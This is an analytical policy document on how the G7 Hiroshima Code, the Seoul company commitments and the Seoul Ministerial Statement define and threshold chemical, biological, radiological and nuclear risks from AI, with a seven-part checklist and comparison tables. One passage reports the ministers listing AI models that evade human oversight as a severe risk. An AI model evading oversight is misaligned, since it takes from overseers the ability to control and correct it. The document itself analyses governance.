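# How the G7 Hiroshima Code and the Seoul AI Commitments Treat Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Risks

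## What the Hiroshima and Seoul texts are, and what a risk definition must contain

The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments are voluntary international texts on managing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One such danger is that an AI model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large industrial democracies in which the European Union also takes part, published the Code in October 2023. Sixteen AI companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted.

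The G7 governments list CBRN risks in the Hiroshima Code. The companies at Seoul promised to manage "severe risks" without naming any hazard. A day later, ministers at the same summit issued a statement that named chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones.

A risk definition must set a threshold as well as name a hazard, so that a company can use it to interpret a test result. Suppose a developer finds that its new model answers advanced questions about viruses better than most graduates do. Whether that amounts to a CBRN risk depends on where the threshold is. Governments and companies may have set one together in the Hiroshima and Seoul texts, or they may have left each developer to set its own.

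All of the texts are soft law, that is, written commitments or guidance that states or companies accept without legal force.

### The Hiroshima Code

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). On 30 October 2023 they welcomed two documents from the process. One was a set of guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. The other was the Code, which they called on developers of advanced systems to commit to (G7 leaders, 2023).

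The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions in eight pages, including testing models, monitoring them after release, reporting publicly on their limits and protecting them from theft. The CBRN wording appears under the first action, on finding and reducing risks. The Code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses). Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse it.

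The governments present the Code as "voluntary guidance", and it has no penalties. They ask organisations to follow it while governments work out more lasting rules, and they let each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. They call it a "living document" that they will update as necessary. They also promised to develop tools for monitoring it, which later led to the OECD questionnaire.

### The Seoul commitments

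The AI Seoul Summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On the opening day, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

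The Seoul commitments are promises by companies about their own conduct, although two governments brokered and published them. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the companies define as highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The companies' main promise was to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks, including its thresholds and the steps it will take when a model reaches them. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company says it will add safeguards or hold a model back.

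The promise on thresholds is fairly detailed about procedure. Each company promises to set out the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose that point, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". If it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. Companies have wide discretion over what a threshold measures. They can base it on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some other factor. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one measures a model's raw ability and the other measures the danger that remains after safeguards.

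Not every signatory had published the framework it promised by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework, while twenty had by then agreed to produce one. In the UK government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

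### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

The clause on chemical and biological weapons is in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on 22 May 2024, the second day of the AI Seoul Summit. The statement is easy to confuse with the Seoul Declaration, a separate document that leaders of ten countries and the European Union had agreed the day before. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration.

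Most of the statement concerns what governments intend to do. The ministers encourage developers to assess and reduce harm, but they create no duty for any company. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds and define the model capabilities that could pose severe risks, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The ministers therefore still considered the definition unfinished in May 2024. China is not among the 27 countries, although a Chinese company had signed the commitments the day before.

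### The OECD reporting framework

The last of the four instruments is a questionnaire. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, a G7 working group asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find a way to monitor voluntary use of the Hiroshima Code. The request followed the G7's Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). After a trial that summer, the OECD opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

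The original version had 39 questions in seven sections, most of them requiring an explanation rather than a yes or no. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may answer if it is based in an eligible country, broadly one that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

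Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. A listing on the OECD's website does not mean that the OECD endorses the organisation or certifies that it complies with the Code. The OECD may remove an organisation whose conduct turns out not to match its report, which is the closest any of the four instruments comes to a sanction.

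### CBRN and the weapons treaties

CBRN covers four different kinds of hazard. Chemical weapons harm through toxicity, and biological weapons through organisms that cause disease or through toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The line between radiological and nuclear is less obvious. In a German-language definition in CIPedia, an online glossary on protecting critical infrastructure, "nuclear" covers nuclear fuel and the effects of chain reactions, and "radiological" covers every other radioactive substance. An Italian definition in the same glossary also includes industrial accidents, road accidents, floods and earthquakes. Unless an author narrows the term, "CBRN risk" can therefore include accidents, such as a leaking tanker, as well as weapons.

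Three older instruments of international law deal with some of these weapons:

- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 and with 189 states parties by the count in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* (UNODA is the United Nations disarmament office), bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological and toxin weapons.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in the same sweeping way, and under it states must destroy their stocks and accept inspections, as the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out (the OPCW is the body that carries the treaty out).
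- The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) obliges all states to give no support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against them.

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a terrorist organisation. All three instruments impose their duties on states, so it is unclear whether an AI developer could take a working definition from them.

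### Why biology is hard to define

The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention faced the problem of definition half a century before AI developers did. They adopted what the jurist Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, in his *Introductory Note* to the convention (2021), describes as a test of type, quantity and purpose, rather than a list of forbidden organisms. States may hold biological agents and toxins only in kinds and amounts justified by disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose. Work on vaccines, antidotes, treatments and protective equipment may all pass that test. A laboratory can therefore lawfully keep a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine, but not as a weapon.

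Chemistry has a similar difficulty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition, as published by the OPCW, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, research, farming or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. But the convention also has schedules, which list chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such lists and no inspection system. Quantity is probably also a weaker guide in biology, because living agents multiply.

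An AI model is badly placed to apply a test of type, quantity and purpose. An inspector can visit a plant, look at the tanks and ask for the order book, but a model has only the user's written question and any reason the user gives, which may be false. The question usually reveals the topic but seldom the quantity, and the model can do little to verify the purpose.

The same knowledge serves medicine and weapons, so naming a field, such as biology, does not settle which answers a model should withhold. Blocking every question about infectious disease would shut out nurses, students and vaccine researchers, but answering every question might help an attacker. A developer therefore has to decide which knowledge is sensitive, how much detail is too much and whose abilities it is worried about. The Security Council recognized both sides of this dilemma in Resolution 1540, where it stated that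 efforts against proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation and that peaceful aims should not serve as cover for proliferation.

### Seven parts of a usable definition

At Seoul the companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. For a CBRN threshold, such an assessment requires a definition with seven parts:

1. **The systems covered.** A definition that applies only to frontier AI moves with the market. A model can drop out of that class because rivals have improved, although it remains just as useful to a weapon-maker as before.
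2. **The hazard or knowledge covered.** This means saying which of the four CBRN fields count, and which knowledge within them, since a school textbook is also biology.
3. **The person helped.** An answer that takes a beginner a long way may be worth nothing to a specialist.
4. **The kind of help.** Explaining a published fact, drawing up a plan and correcting a failed laboratory step are different services.
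5. **The baseline for comparison.** The person might otherwise have had a library, a search engine or an older AI model.
6. **The severity of harm.** A single poisoning and an epidemic may both involve a CBRN agent.
7. **Who measures it, and how.** The company's own staff, a contractor or a government institute might run the test, using written questions, expert judgement or a trial with human participants.

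The checklist is this reference's own device. Neither the G7 nor the Seoul signatories adopted it, and no company has promised to meet it.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with a baseline of what they could do without it. In an invented example, three groups of 100 beginners attempt a harmless practice task in a laboratory. Four succeed working from memory, 10 succeed with a search engine, and 15 succeed with a search engine and an AI model. The group with the model did 3.75 times as well as the group working from memory (15 ÷ 4), but 1.5 times as well as the group with only a search engine (15 ÷ 10). If the company's threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the model exceeds it only when compared with working from memory. Testing trained biologists instead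 of beginners could also change the figures.

A definition can have all seven parts and still be poor, because a company can precisely state a threshold that is far too high. A gap in a public document also does not prove that the company has no answer. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit, and said they would share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. The checklist therefore covers only what a company or government has made public, which may not be everything it has decided.

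## What the Hiroshima Code says about CBRN risks

The Hiroshima Code covers CBRN risks in one 31-word entry, the first in a list of seven risks under Action 1. The list also includes cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and threats to democratic values. The eleven guiding principles that the G7 published the same day have no such list and do not mention CBRN.

Organisations that endorse the Code "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate" when they design and carry out tests. The list includes "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks". The Code gives one example of these, which is that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", "including for non-state actors".

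### The entry phrase by phrase

A company fulfils its duty to "devote attention" to CBRN risks by including them in its test plan, whatever the tests find. Later in Action 1, organisations also commit to work with others to "assess and adopt mitigation measures" for the listed risks, "in particular systemic risks". However, the G7 did not define a systemic risk or state how serious a risk must be to require mitigation.

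The qualifier "as appropriate" makes sense for some developers. A university laboratory that endorses the Code and builds a translation model, for example, would gain little from radiological tests. But the G7 gave no criterion for what is appropriate, so the developer of a general-purpose chatbot could decide that chemical tests were unnecessary and still claim to follow the Code.

Everything after "such as" is only an example, so other CBRN risks might count too, such as an AI system that mismanages a chemical plant, or one that helps an experienced state laboratory improve a weapon it already has. The Code is unclear about accidents. Action 1 says that testing should address risks "whether accidental or intentional", which suggests that the chemical plant case counts. However, a separate entry on the list already covers AI systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical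 infrastructure, so the case may belong there instead.

In economics, "barriers to entry" are the costs and obstacles that keep newcomers out of a market. Here the newcomers are people who could not previously make or obtain a weapon. Testing whether a model lowers these barriers means assessing the difference it makes, which is close to the idea of uplift. The phrase does not specify which barrier matters (knowledge, practical skill, money, equipment or materials), how far it must fall, or what the model should be compared with. Without a minimum threshold, even a model that saves a chemistry student a few hours of library research lowers a barrier.

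The Code includes non-state actors without excluding states, so helping a government's weapons programme also counts as a risk. It does not specify a level of skill, and the term "non-state actors" covers both a lone teenager and a wealthy organisation with trained chemists.

The list of weapons activities has no comma between "design" and "acquisition", either in the copy on the Japanese foreign ministry's website or in the G7 text on the internal affairs ministry's site. Read literally, it would cover acquiring a design but not buying or stealing a finished weapon. The omission is much more likely a mistake, because an earlier American text with almost the same wording has the comma. The list also leaves out production, stockpiling and transfer, which the Biological Weapons Convention bans by name, although "development" might cover production.

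### The entry against the seven-part checklist

The text around the CBRN entry adds some of the missing detail. Action 1 calls for both internal and independent external testing, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several points in a model's life, especially before release. Even with this text, the Code only partly addresses five of the seven points and does not address the other two.

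| Part of a definition | What the Code supplies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "The most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI, with no measure of "advanced" | Partly |
| Hazard or knowledge covered | All four CBRN fields, but no indication of which knowledge within them is sensitive | Partly |
| Person helped | Non-state actors among others, at any level of skill | Partly |
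| Kind of help | Stages of work on a weapon, but not types of assistance such as planning or correcting mistakes | Partly |
| Baseline for comparison | None, although "lower" implies a comparison | Missing |
| Severity of harm | None for CBRN | Missing |
| Who measures it, and how | Internal and external testers, with red-teaming as one method, but no particular test or pass mark | Partly |

The lack of a baseline and a measure of severity is a serious gap, because a developer needs both to decide what to do about a test result. The closest the G7 came to a scale of harm is the last entry on the list, which covers an event that could set off "a chain reaction" of damage affecting "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. The G7 did not connect this entry to the CBRN entry, and "up to" sets a maximum level of harm, whereas a threshold would need a minimum.

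### Defensive uses in the cyber entry

The next entry on the list concerns offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The G7 adds that these may also have "useful defensive applications", so a developer could have good reason to include them. A company that sells a tool for finding flaws in its customers' networks can cite that qualification. The CBRN entry has no such qualification for vaccine research, industrial chemistry or nuclear medicine.

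Part of the difference comes from how the Code frames the two entries. Attackers and defenders both use the ability to find software flaws, so the cyber entry needs a qualification. The CBRN entry concerns weapons development, which is already a misuse, and a drafter might reasonably think it has no legitimate use to protect.

That explanation works less well once testing begins, because a tester sees only how a model answers questions, and researchers and weapon-makers may ask the same ones. The Code's closest counterweight to Action 1 is Action 9, which encourages organisations to develop AI for global health, but the G7 did not say how to weigh the two against each other. A company could therefore find support in the Code for refusing nearly all questions about pathogens, or very few.

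### Other clauses that might fill the gaps

Action 1 says that testing and mitigation should seek to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The word "unreasonable" implies that some risks are reasonable, so a developer may presumably weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. Negligence law also relies on reasonableness, but courts decide case by case what is reasonable. The Code has no court or similar body, so the developer makes that judgement.

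The Code is firmer in its introduction, where it states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that facilitate terrorism, "promote criminal misuse" or create "substantial risks" to people's safety and rights. The G7 calls such conduct "not acceptable". This is the closest the Code comes to a prohibition, and knowingly helping a terrorist group make a nerve agent would surely breach it. The prohibition is harder to apply to a company that knows only that its model might help someone. In that case "facilitate" is no more precise than "lower barriers", since a chemistry textbook can also facilitate terrorism.

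Earlier wording was arguably stricter. In October 2023 the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* warned against systems that facilitate terrorism or "enable criminal misuse". The corresponding sentence in the final Code is about how organisations develop and deploy systems, and it uses "promote" instead of "enable". The final guiding principles kept "enable". If a poisoner gets useful answers from a public chatbot, its developer has arguably enabled the crime but has hardly promoted it. The change may have been only stylistic, but on a strict reading it narrows the sentence.

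The G7 also asks organisations to follow a "risk-based approach" and to act in a manner "commensurate to the risks". This is reasonable advice on how to divide effort, but it cannot serve as a definition of CBRN risk, because a developer must be able to measure that risk before matching its effort to it.

Governments have similar freedom, because the Code lets different jurisdictions "take their own unique approaches" to carrying out its actions. In a statement of 7 September 2023, ministers of the G7 (2023) had listed the options as laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination. Two G7 members could therefore adopt different CBRN thresholds and both be implementing the Code, so a company that operates in both would have no common government definition to rely on.

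One clause could at least bring a company's own definition into the open. Action 3 asks developers to publish transparency reports on significant new releases, with details of their safety and security evaluations and the results of red-teaming. A report that explained why a CBRN result was acceptable would reveal the company's threshold. Action 3 does not mention CBRN, however, and a general account of safety testing would seem to satisfy it. (The OECD questionnaire is a separate channel for such answers.)

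### The White House wording of July 2023

The CBRN entry almost certainly comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of eight voluntary commitments by AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to make them, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies promised to red-team their models and listed five areas for attention.

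The first five entries in the G7 list are in the same order as in the American one, and the qualification about defensive cyber uses shares 21 consecutive words with the American version. The American text also has the same contrast between the cyber and CBRN entries, which explains why it appears in the G7's. In the July document, the US government promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", so the wording could plausibly have reached the G7 that way. The table below compares the two versions.

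| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "give significant attention to the following" | "devote attention to the following risks as appropriate" |
| Hazards | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" |
| Pathway to harm | "lower barriers to entry" | "lower barriers to entry" |
| Actors | None named | "including for non-state actors" |
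| Activities | "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |
| Systems | Generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | The most advanced AI systems, with no model named |

The G7 broadened the White House wording by adding nuclear risks and non-state actors, but weakened it by removing "significant" and inserting "as appropriate". The two changes may be connected. The White House was dealing with a few large companies, while the G7 was writing for any organisation that builds advanced AI, including university departments, where a duty to give significant attention to nuclear weapons would have seemed out of place.

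The American text is the more precise of the two about which systems it covers. A company could compare its new model with the ones on the list and decide whether the commitment applied. But a model no more powerful than GPT-4 fell outside the commitment, regardless of what it could do in biology.

The White House text also describes the evaluation of model safety as "an open area of scientific inquiry", wording the G7 did not carry over. The American drafters and the companies therefore acknowledged that methods for measuring these dangers were immature. That may best explain why the wording lists subjects to study but sets no pass mark.

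### Drafting and consultation

The public record shows when the CBRN entry appeared but not who proposed it. On 31 May 2023, at a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, the European Commission announced that it intended to work on a code, according to its *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). Over the summer the OECD compiled a report on G7 members' priorities. G7 ministers summarised the report in September, listing concerns that included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and "security and safety". They did not mention CBRN weapons. In the same statement they outlined ten possible principles, several close to the White House commitments, but named no hazards to test for.

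On 13 October the G7 released eleven draft principles, and the European Commission opened a survey on them that closed on 20 October (Covington, 2023). Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023) reports that US agencies sought comments on the same draft. Advance publicity, such as EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023), had described the European survey as a consultation on the Code, but respondents received the draft principles. These had no list of hazards, so respondents could have suggested one but had no CBRN wording to criticise.

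Critics also objected to the principles' short timetable and weak status. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objected that the principles would not enable people harmed by AI systems to complain to a regulator or go to court.

The Code came out on 30 October, seventeen days after the draft principles. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), citing government sources, reports that negotiators reached agreement while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy. His visit is consistent with American influence on the text, but it does not show that US officials supplied the CBRN entry.

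The G7 added CBRN to the testing stage but dropped the only provision that might have covered it earlier, during training. Under draft principle 11, organisations were to adopt safeguards on training data "which could result in harmful model capabilities". A developer could have read that as a reason to filter detailed weapons information out of the data before training a model. Action 11 of the final Code deals with data quality, bias, privacy and intellectual property, and omits the clause on harmful capabilities.

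### Whether the G7 has revised the Code

On 1 December 2023, G7 ministers repeated the promise to keep the Code under review (G7, 2023). No revision appears to have followed. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the Hiroshima AI Process's output under the Japanese, Italian and Canadian presidencies of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and still presents the original Code. A timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the AI policy research group CAIDP, goes from the Code's publication to the 2024 work on monitoring it, with no new edition in between.

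As far as the public record shows, the CBRN entry still has its 2023 wording, including the missing comma, though these sources cannot rule out a change in 2026. The OECD published a second version of its questionnaire that year, but this changed how organisations report on the Code, not the actions in it.

### The case that the entry is a definition

A defender of the Code could reply that a definition does not need a number. The Code describes a pathway to harm, in which a model removes obstacles and brings someone closer to a weapon, and it names a class of actor. Together these exclude much of what "CBRN risk" means elsewhere, such as the floods and earthquakes in the Italian definition in CIPedia. They also prevent a developer from arguing that its public chatbot is irrelevant because only governments can build such weapons. Some readers took the entry seriously. Information Age's *G7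 warns of AI self-replication risk*, for example, reported it as a warning that AI could lower barriers to weapons development.

The argument is right about the entry's subject. "Such as" and "including" introduce examples, so strictly speaking the pathway and the actor do not limit the category. But lawyers often interpret a general term in light of its examples, and read that way, the entry is mainly about weapons.

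The argument fails when a developer has to act on a result. In the invented laboratory trial with groups of 100 beginners, 15 succeeded with the model, 10 with only a search engine and 4 from memory, so the model lowered the barrier by either comparison. One company might compare the 15 with the 10, call the rise modest and release the model. Another might compare the 15 with the 4 and hold its model back. Both would have devoted attention to the risk, and neither would have misread the Code's entry on it.

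The entry would be more useful for criticizing a company that did nothing about these risks. If the developer of a leading general-purpose model endorsed the Code but never tested whether the model could help someone build a weapon, it would struggle to explain why such tests were not "appropriate". A developer that ran the tests would still have to decide for itself which results should stop a release.

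## What the Seoul texts say about chemical and biological weapons

The G7's Hiroshima Code covers hazards, actors and weapons activities in a single entry. The Seoul AI Commitments, made by companies, cover the procedure for setting thresholds, while the ministers' statement issued a day later covers chemical and biological weapons.

### The company commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments do not contain the words "chemical", "biological", "radiological", "nuclear" or "weapon", at least in AGORA's unofficial copy, which may omit footnotes. The companies promised to red-team their models for "severe and novel threats" but gave no examples. They were more specific about protecting their own models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

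Under paragraph II, the companies "will" set out thresholds and assess whether a model has breached them, including how close it has come. The paragraph's other provisions use the weaker "should". The thresholds should draw on input from trusted actors, align with relevant international agreements to which the company's home government is a party, and come with an explanation and specific examples.

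These duties require a company to publish thresholds with certain features, but the companies did not agree on what any threshold should cover or how high it should be. A developer whose safety framework deals only with large-scale fraud could satisfy paragraph II by consulting its government, explaining its reasoning, giving examples and describing a test that an auditor could repeat, without asking its model any questions about biology. A critic could make a good argument that paragraph I requires companies to assess the risks their models pose, and that help with biological weapons is obviously one of them. But the companies supplied no list of severe risks, so this argument depends on the critic's own view of which risks are severe.

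They also did not state who decides that a risk is intolerable. The law firm Freshfields reads the text as leaving that judgement to each company, and Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, seems to have read it the same way. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), she described the companies' task as setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models".

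Outsiders have little influence over that decision. The companies did not define "trusted actors". A home government is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, so a company with customers in fifty countries has reason to consult only one government. In paragraph VIII, the companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks of their AI systems. A company that consulted nobody would fall short of paragraph II, but it could satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so.

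At the end of the text, the companies added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This is probably the most demanding duty, because a company can't meet it just by promising not to release "dangerous" models. But the companies did not promise that an outsider could make the assessment. The duty also doesn't limit how high a threshold can be set, since a tenfold rise in beginners' success rate would be as easy to check as a doubling.

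A company may also change its threshold later. The signatories noted that their approaches "may evolve" with the science and promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them, so critics can at least compare an old threshold with a new one.

### Specialised biological models

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, a term the companies limit to general-purpose models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks". This excludes specialised biological models, which developers train mainly on data such as protein structures or genetic sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. However capable such a model becomes, the commitments do not require its developer to set a threshold for it, test it or explain its release.

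The omission matters because specialised models could help different people than chatbots do. A chatbot might explain a standard procedure to a beginner, while a design tool might help a trained scientist do something new. A threshold that a company wrote for chatbots and beginners might not catch the scientist's use, even if the company applied it to the design tool.

The boundary is also awkward to apply. The definition covers "models or systems", and developers can connect a general-purpose chatbot to a specialised biological model so that the chatbot runs it for the user. The combination could well count as a frontier system, and under paragraph I the company would have to consider the context in which people use it. The commitments would then cover the biological model when a chatbot runs it, but not when a scientist runs it directly.

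There was a practical case for limiting the commitments to general-purpose models, since the signatories were mostly known for these and having to publish thresholds for every narrow scientific tool would have been a heavy burden. The Hiroshima Code has no such limit, and its "most advanced AI systems" could arguably include a leading biology model. The ministers at Seoul used "frontier AI" without defining it, so it is unclear whether they meant to exclude specialised models.

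### The Ministerial Statement

In paragraph 1.3 of their statement, the ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognized that severe risks could come from a model's potential ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, "as well as their means of delivery".

The ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist" is stricter than the Code's "lower barriers to entry". Saving a chemistry student a few hours of library research would fit the Code's phrase but hardly the ministers'. "Meaningfully" sets some minimum level of help, but the ministers did not explain how to measure it or what the model's help should be compared with.

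The ministers mentioned only help for non-state actors, whereas the G7 Code includes non-state actors among others, so help for a government's weapons programme falls outside the ministers' example. On the same day, the UK government used the less specific term "malicious actors", which could include states. The ministers covered more weapons activities than the G7, adding production and means of delivery. Help with a device for carrying a weapon to its target would therefore count even if the model gave no help with the chemical or organism inside.

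The ministers did not mention radiological or nuclear weapons, and they gave no reason. They may have thought that getting scarce, closely guarded material is a bigger obstacle to making these weapons than getting information, but this is a guess. They did not rule these weapons out, since they wrote of guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks" and gave chemical and biological weapons as one example of a severe risk, alongside models that evade human oversight. In the sentence after the weapons example, they also cited Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear weapons. Still, a company that based its test plan on paragraph 1.3 would cover only two of the four CBRN fields.

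The ministers used cautious language throughout. They said that severe risks "could" arise from a "potential" capability, and that assessing these risks "may" involve defining and measuring what a model can do. They did not claim that any existing model had this capability.

The companies promised to identify the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, whereas the ministers wanted to identify the earlier point at which a risk becomes severe if nobody has reduced it. Donelan said that companies would decide when to withhold a model, and countries would together set "thresholds where risks become severe". Without a government threshold, each company has to decide for itself both when a risk is severe and when it is intolerable.

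### The three texts compared

The table sets the Code, the commitments and the statement against the seven-part checklist.

| Part of a definition | Hiroshima Code | Seoul commitments | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "The most advanced AI systems", with no measure | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier AI", with no definition |
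| Hazard or knowledge covered | All four CBRN fields | None named | Chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery |
| Person helped | Non-state actors, among others | None named | Non-state actors |
| Kind of help | Lowering barriers to weapons development, acquisition or use | None named | Meaningful assistance with development, production, acquisition or use |
| Baseline for comparison | None | None | None |
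| Severity of harm | None for CBRN | "Severe" and "intolerable", for the company to interpret | "Severe", with no definition |
| Who measures it, and how | Internal and external testers, with red-teaming as one method | The company, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" | "Credible external evaluations", with testing guidelines to follow |

A generous reader could combine the best entry in each row into a rule about general-purpose models that meaningfully assist non-state actors with any of the four kinds of weapon. That rule would be better than any of the three texts alone, but it would still have no baseline and no usable measure of severity. No single group has agreed to it, since governments wrote two of the texts and companies made the promises in the third.

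The Seoul AI Commitments say that companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are "party". This clause more naturally refers to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons than to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, because states are usually "party" to treaties and the statement is not a treaty. The statement also did not exist on the day the companies made their promise. If it did count as a relevant agreement, its example of chemical and biological weapons would become part of that promise. The home governments of 15 of the 16 original signatories agreed to the statement. The exception was China, the home of Zhipu.ai.

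### Whether the weapons treaties supply the definition

On that reading, neither the companies nor the ministers needed to define these weapons, because states had already done so. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540. The home countries of the original signatories (the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China) all belong to both conventions, so Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, has the same treaties to align with as its American rivals. But Israel, one of the 27 countries behind the Ministerial Statement, belongs to neither.

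Lawyers call the conventions' test of purpose the general-purpose criterion, though the phrase appears in neither text. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this test to any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes include peaceful work, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare.

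Chlorine shows how the general-purpose criterion works. It is an ordinary industrial chemical, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article about the investigation of a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm or kill. The criterion's great advantage is that it also covers substances nobody has yet invented, such as a new toxic compound proposed by an AI model, which a fixed list would miss.

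The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon is hard to use for sorting a model's answers. It covers toxic chemicals, munitions or devices, and equipment for using those munitions or devices, but not text. A developer therefore has to judge whether an answer would help someone obtain a weapon, and the definition does not set a limit on how much help is too much. Resolution 1540 is more relevant because it bans support for non-state actors seeking such weapons, but it provides no scale for judging how useful an answer is.

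A model can also seldom verify a user's purpose, but a company could apply part of the treaty test by checking its users rather than their questions. It might give fuller answers to a vaccine laboratory that has proved its identity than to an anonymous account. The laboratory's known work would then serve as evidence of its purpose, in place of an inspector's site visit. This would be a sensible use of the criterion for deciding who gets access to a model, but it would not show whether the model had crossed a threshold.

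The treaty definition is also too broad for a text about severe risks. According to The Trench, chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone deliberately uses it to harm or kill a person or an animal, so poisoning one neighbour would qualify. A company that adopted the definition unchanged would have to treat help with that poisoning as a chemical weapons risk. To limit its threshold to mass casualties, it would have to add its own measure of severity.

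The chemical convention's annex, as published by the OPCW (2019), states that its schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A developer might prefer to use the schedules as a filter, because software can easily check a question against a list, but the filter would make mistakes in both directions. It would block a nurse's question about how to treat a patient exposed to a listed nerve agent, and a historian's question about when armies first stockpiled it. It would allow a question about misusing chlorine, which is not on any schedule.

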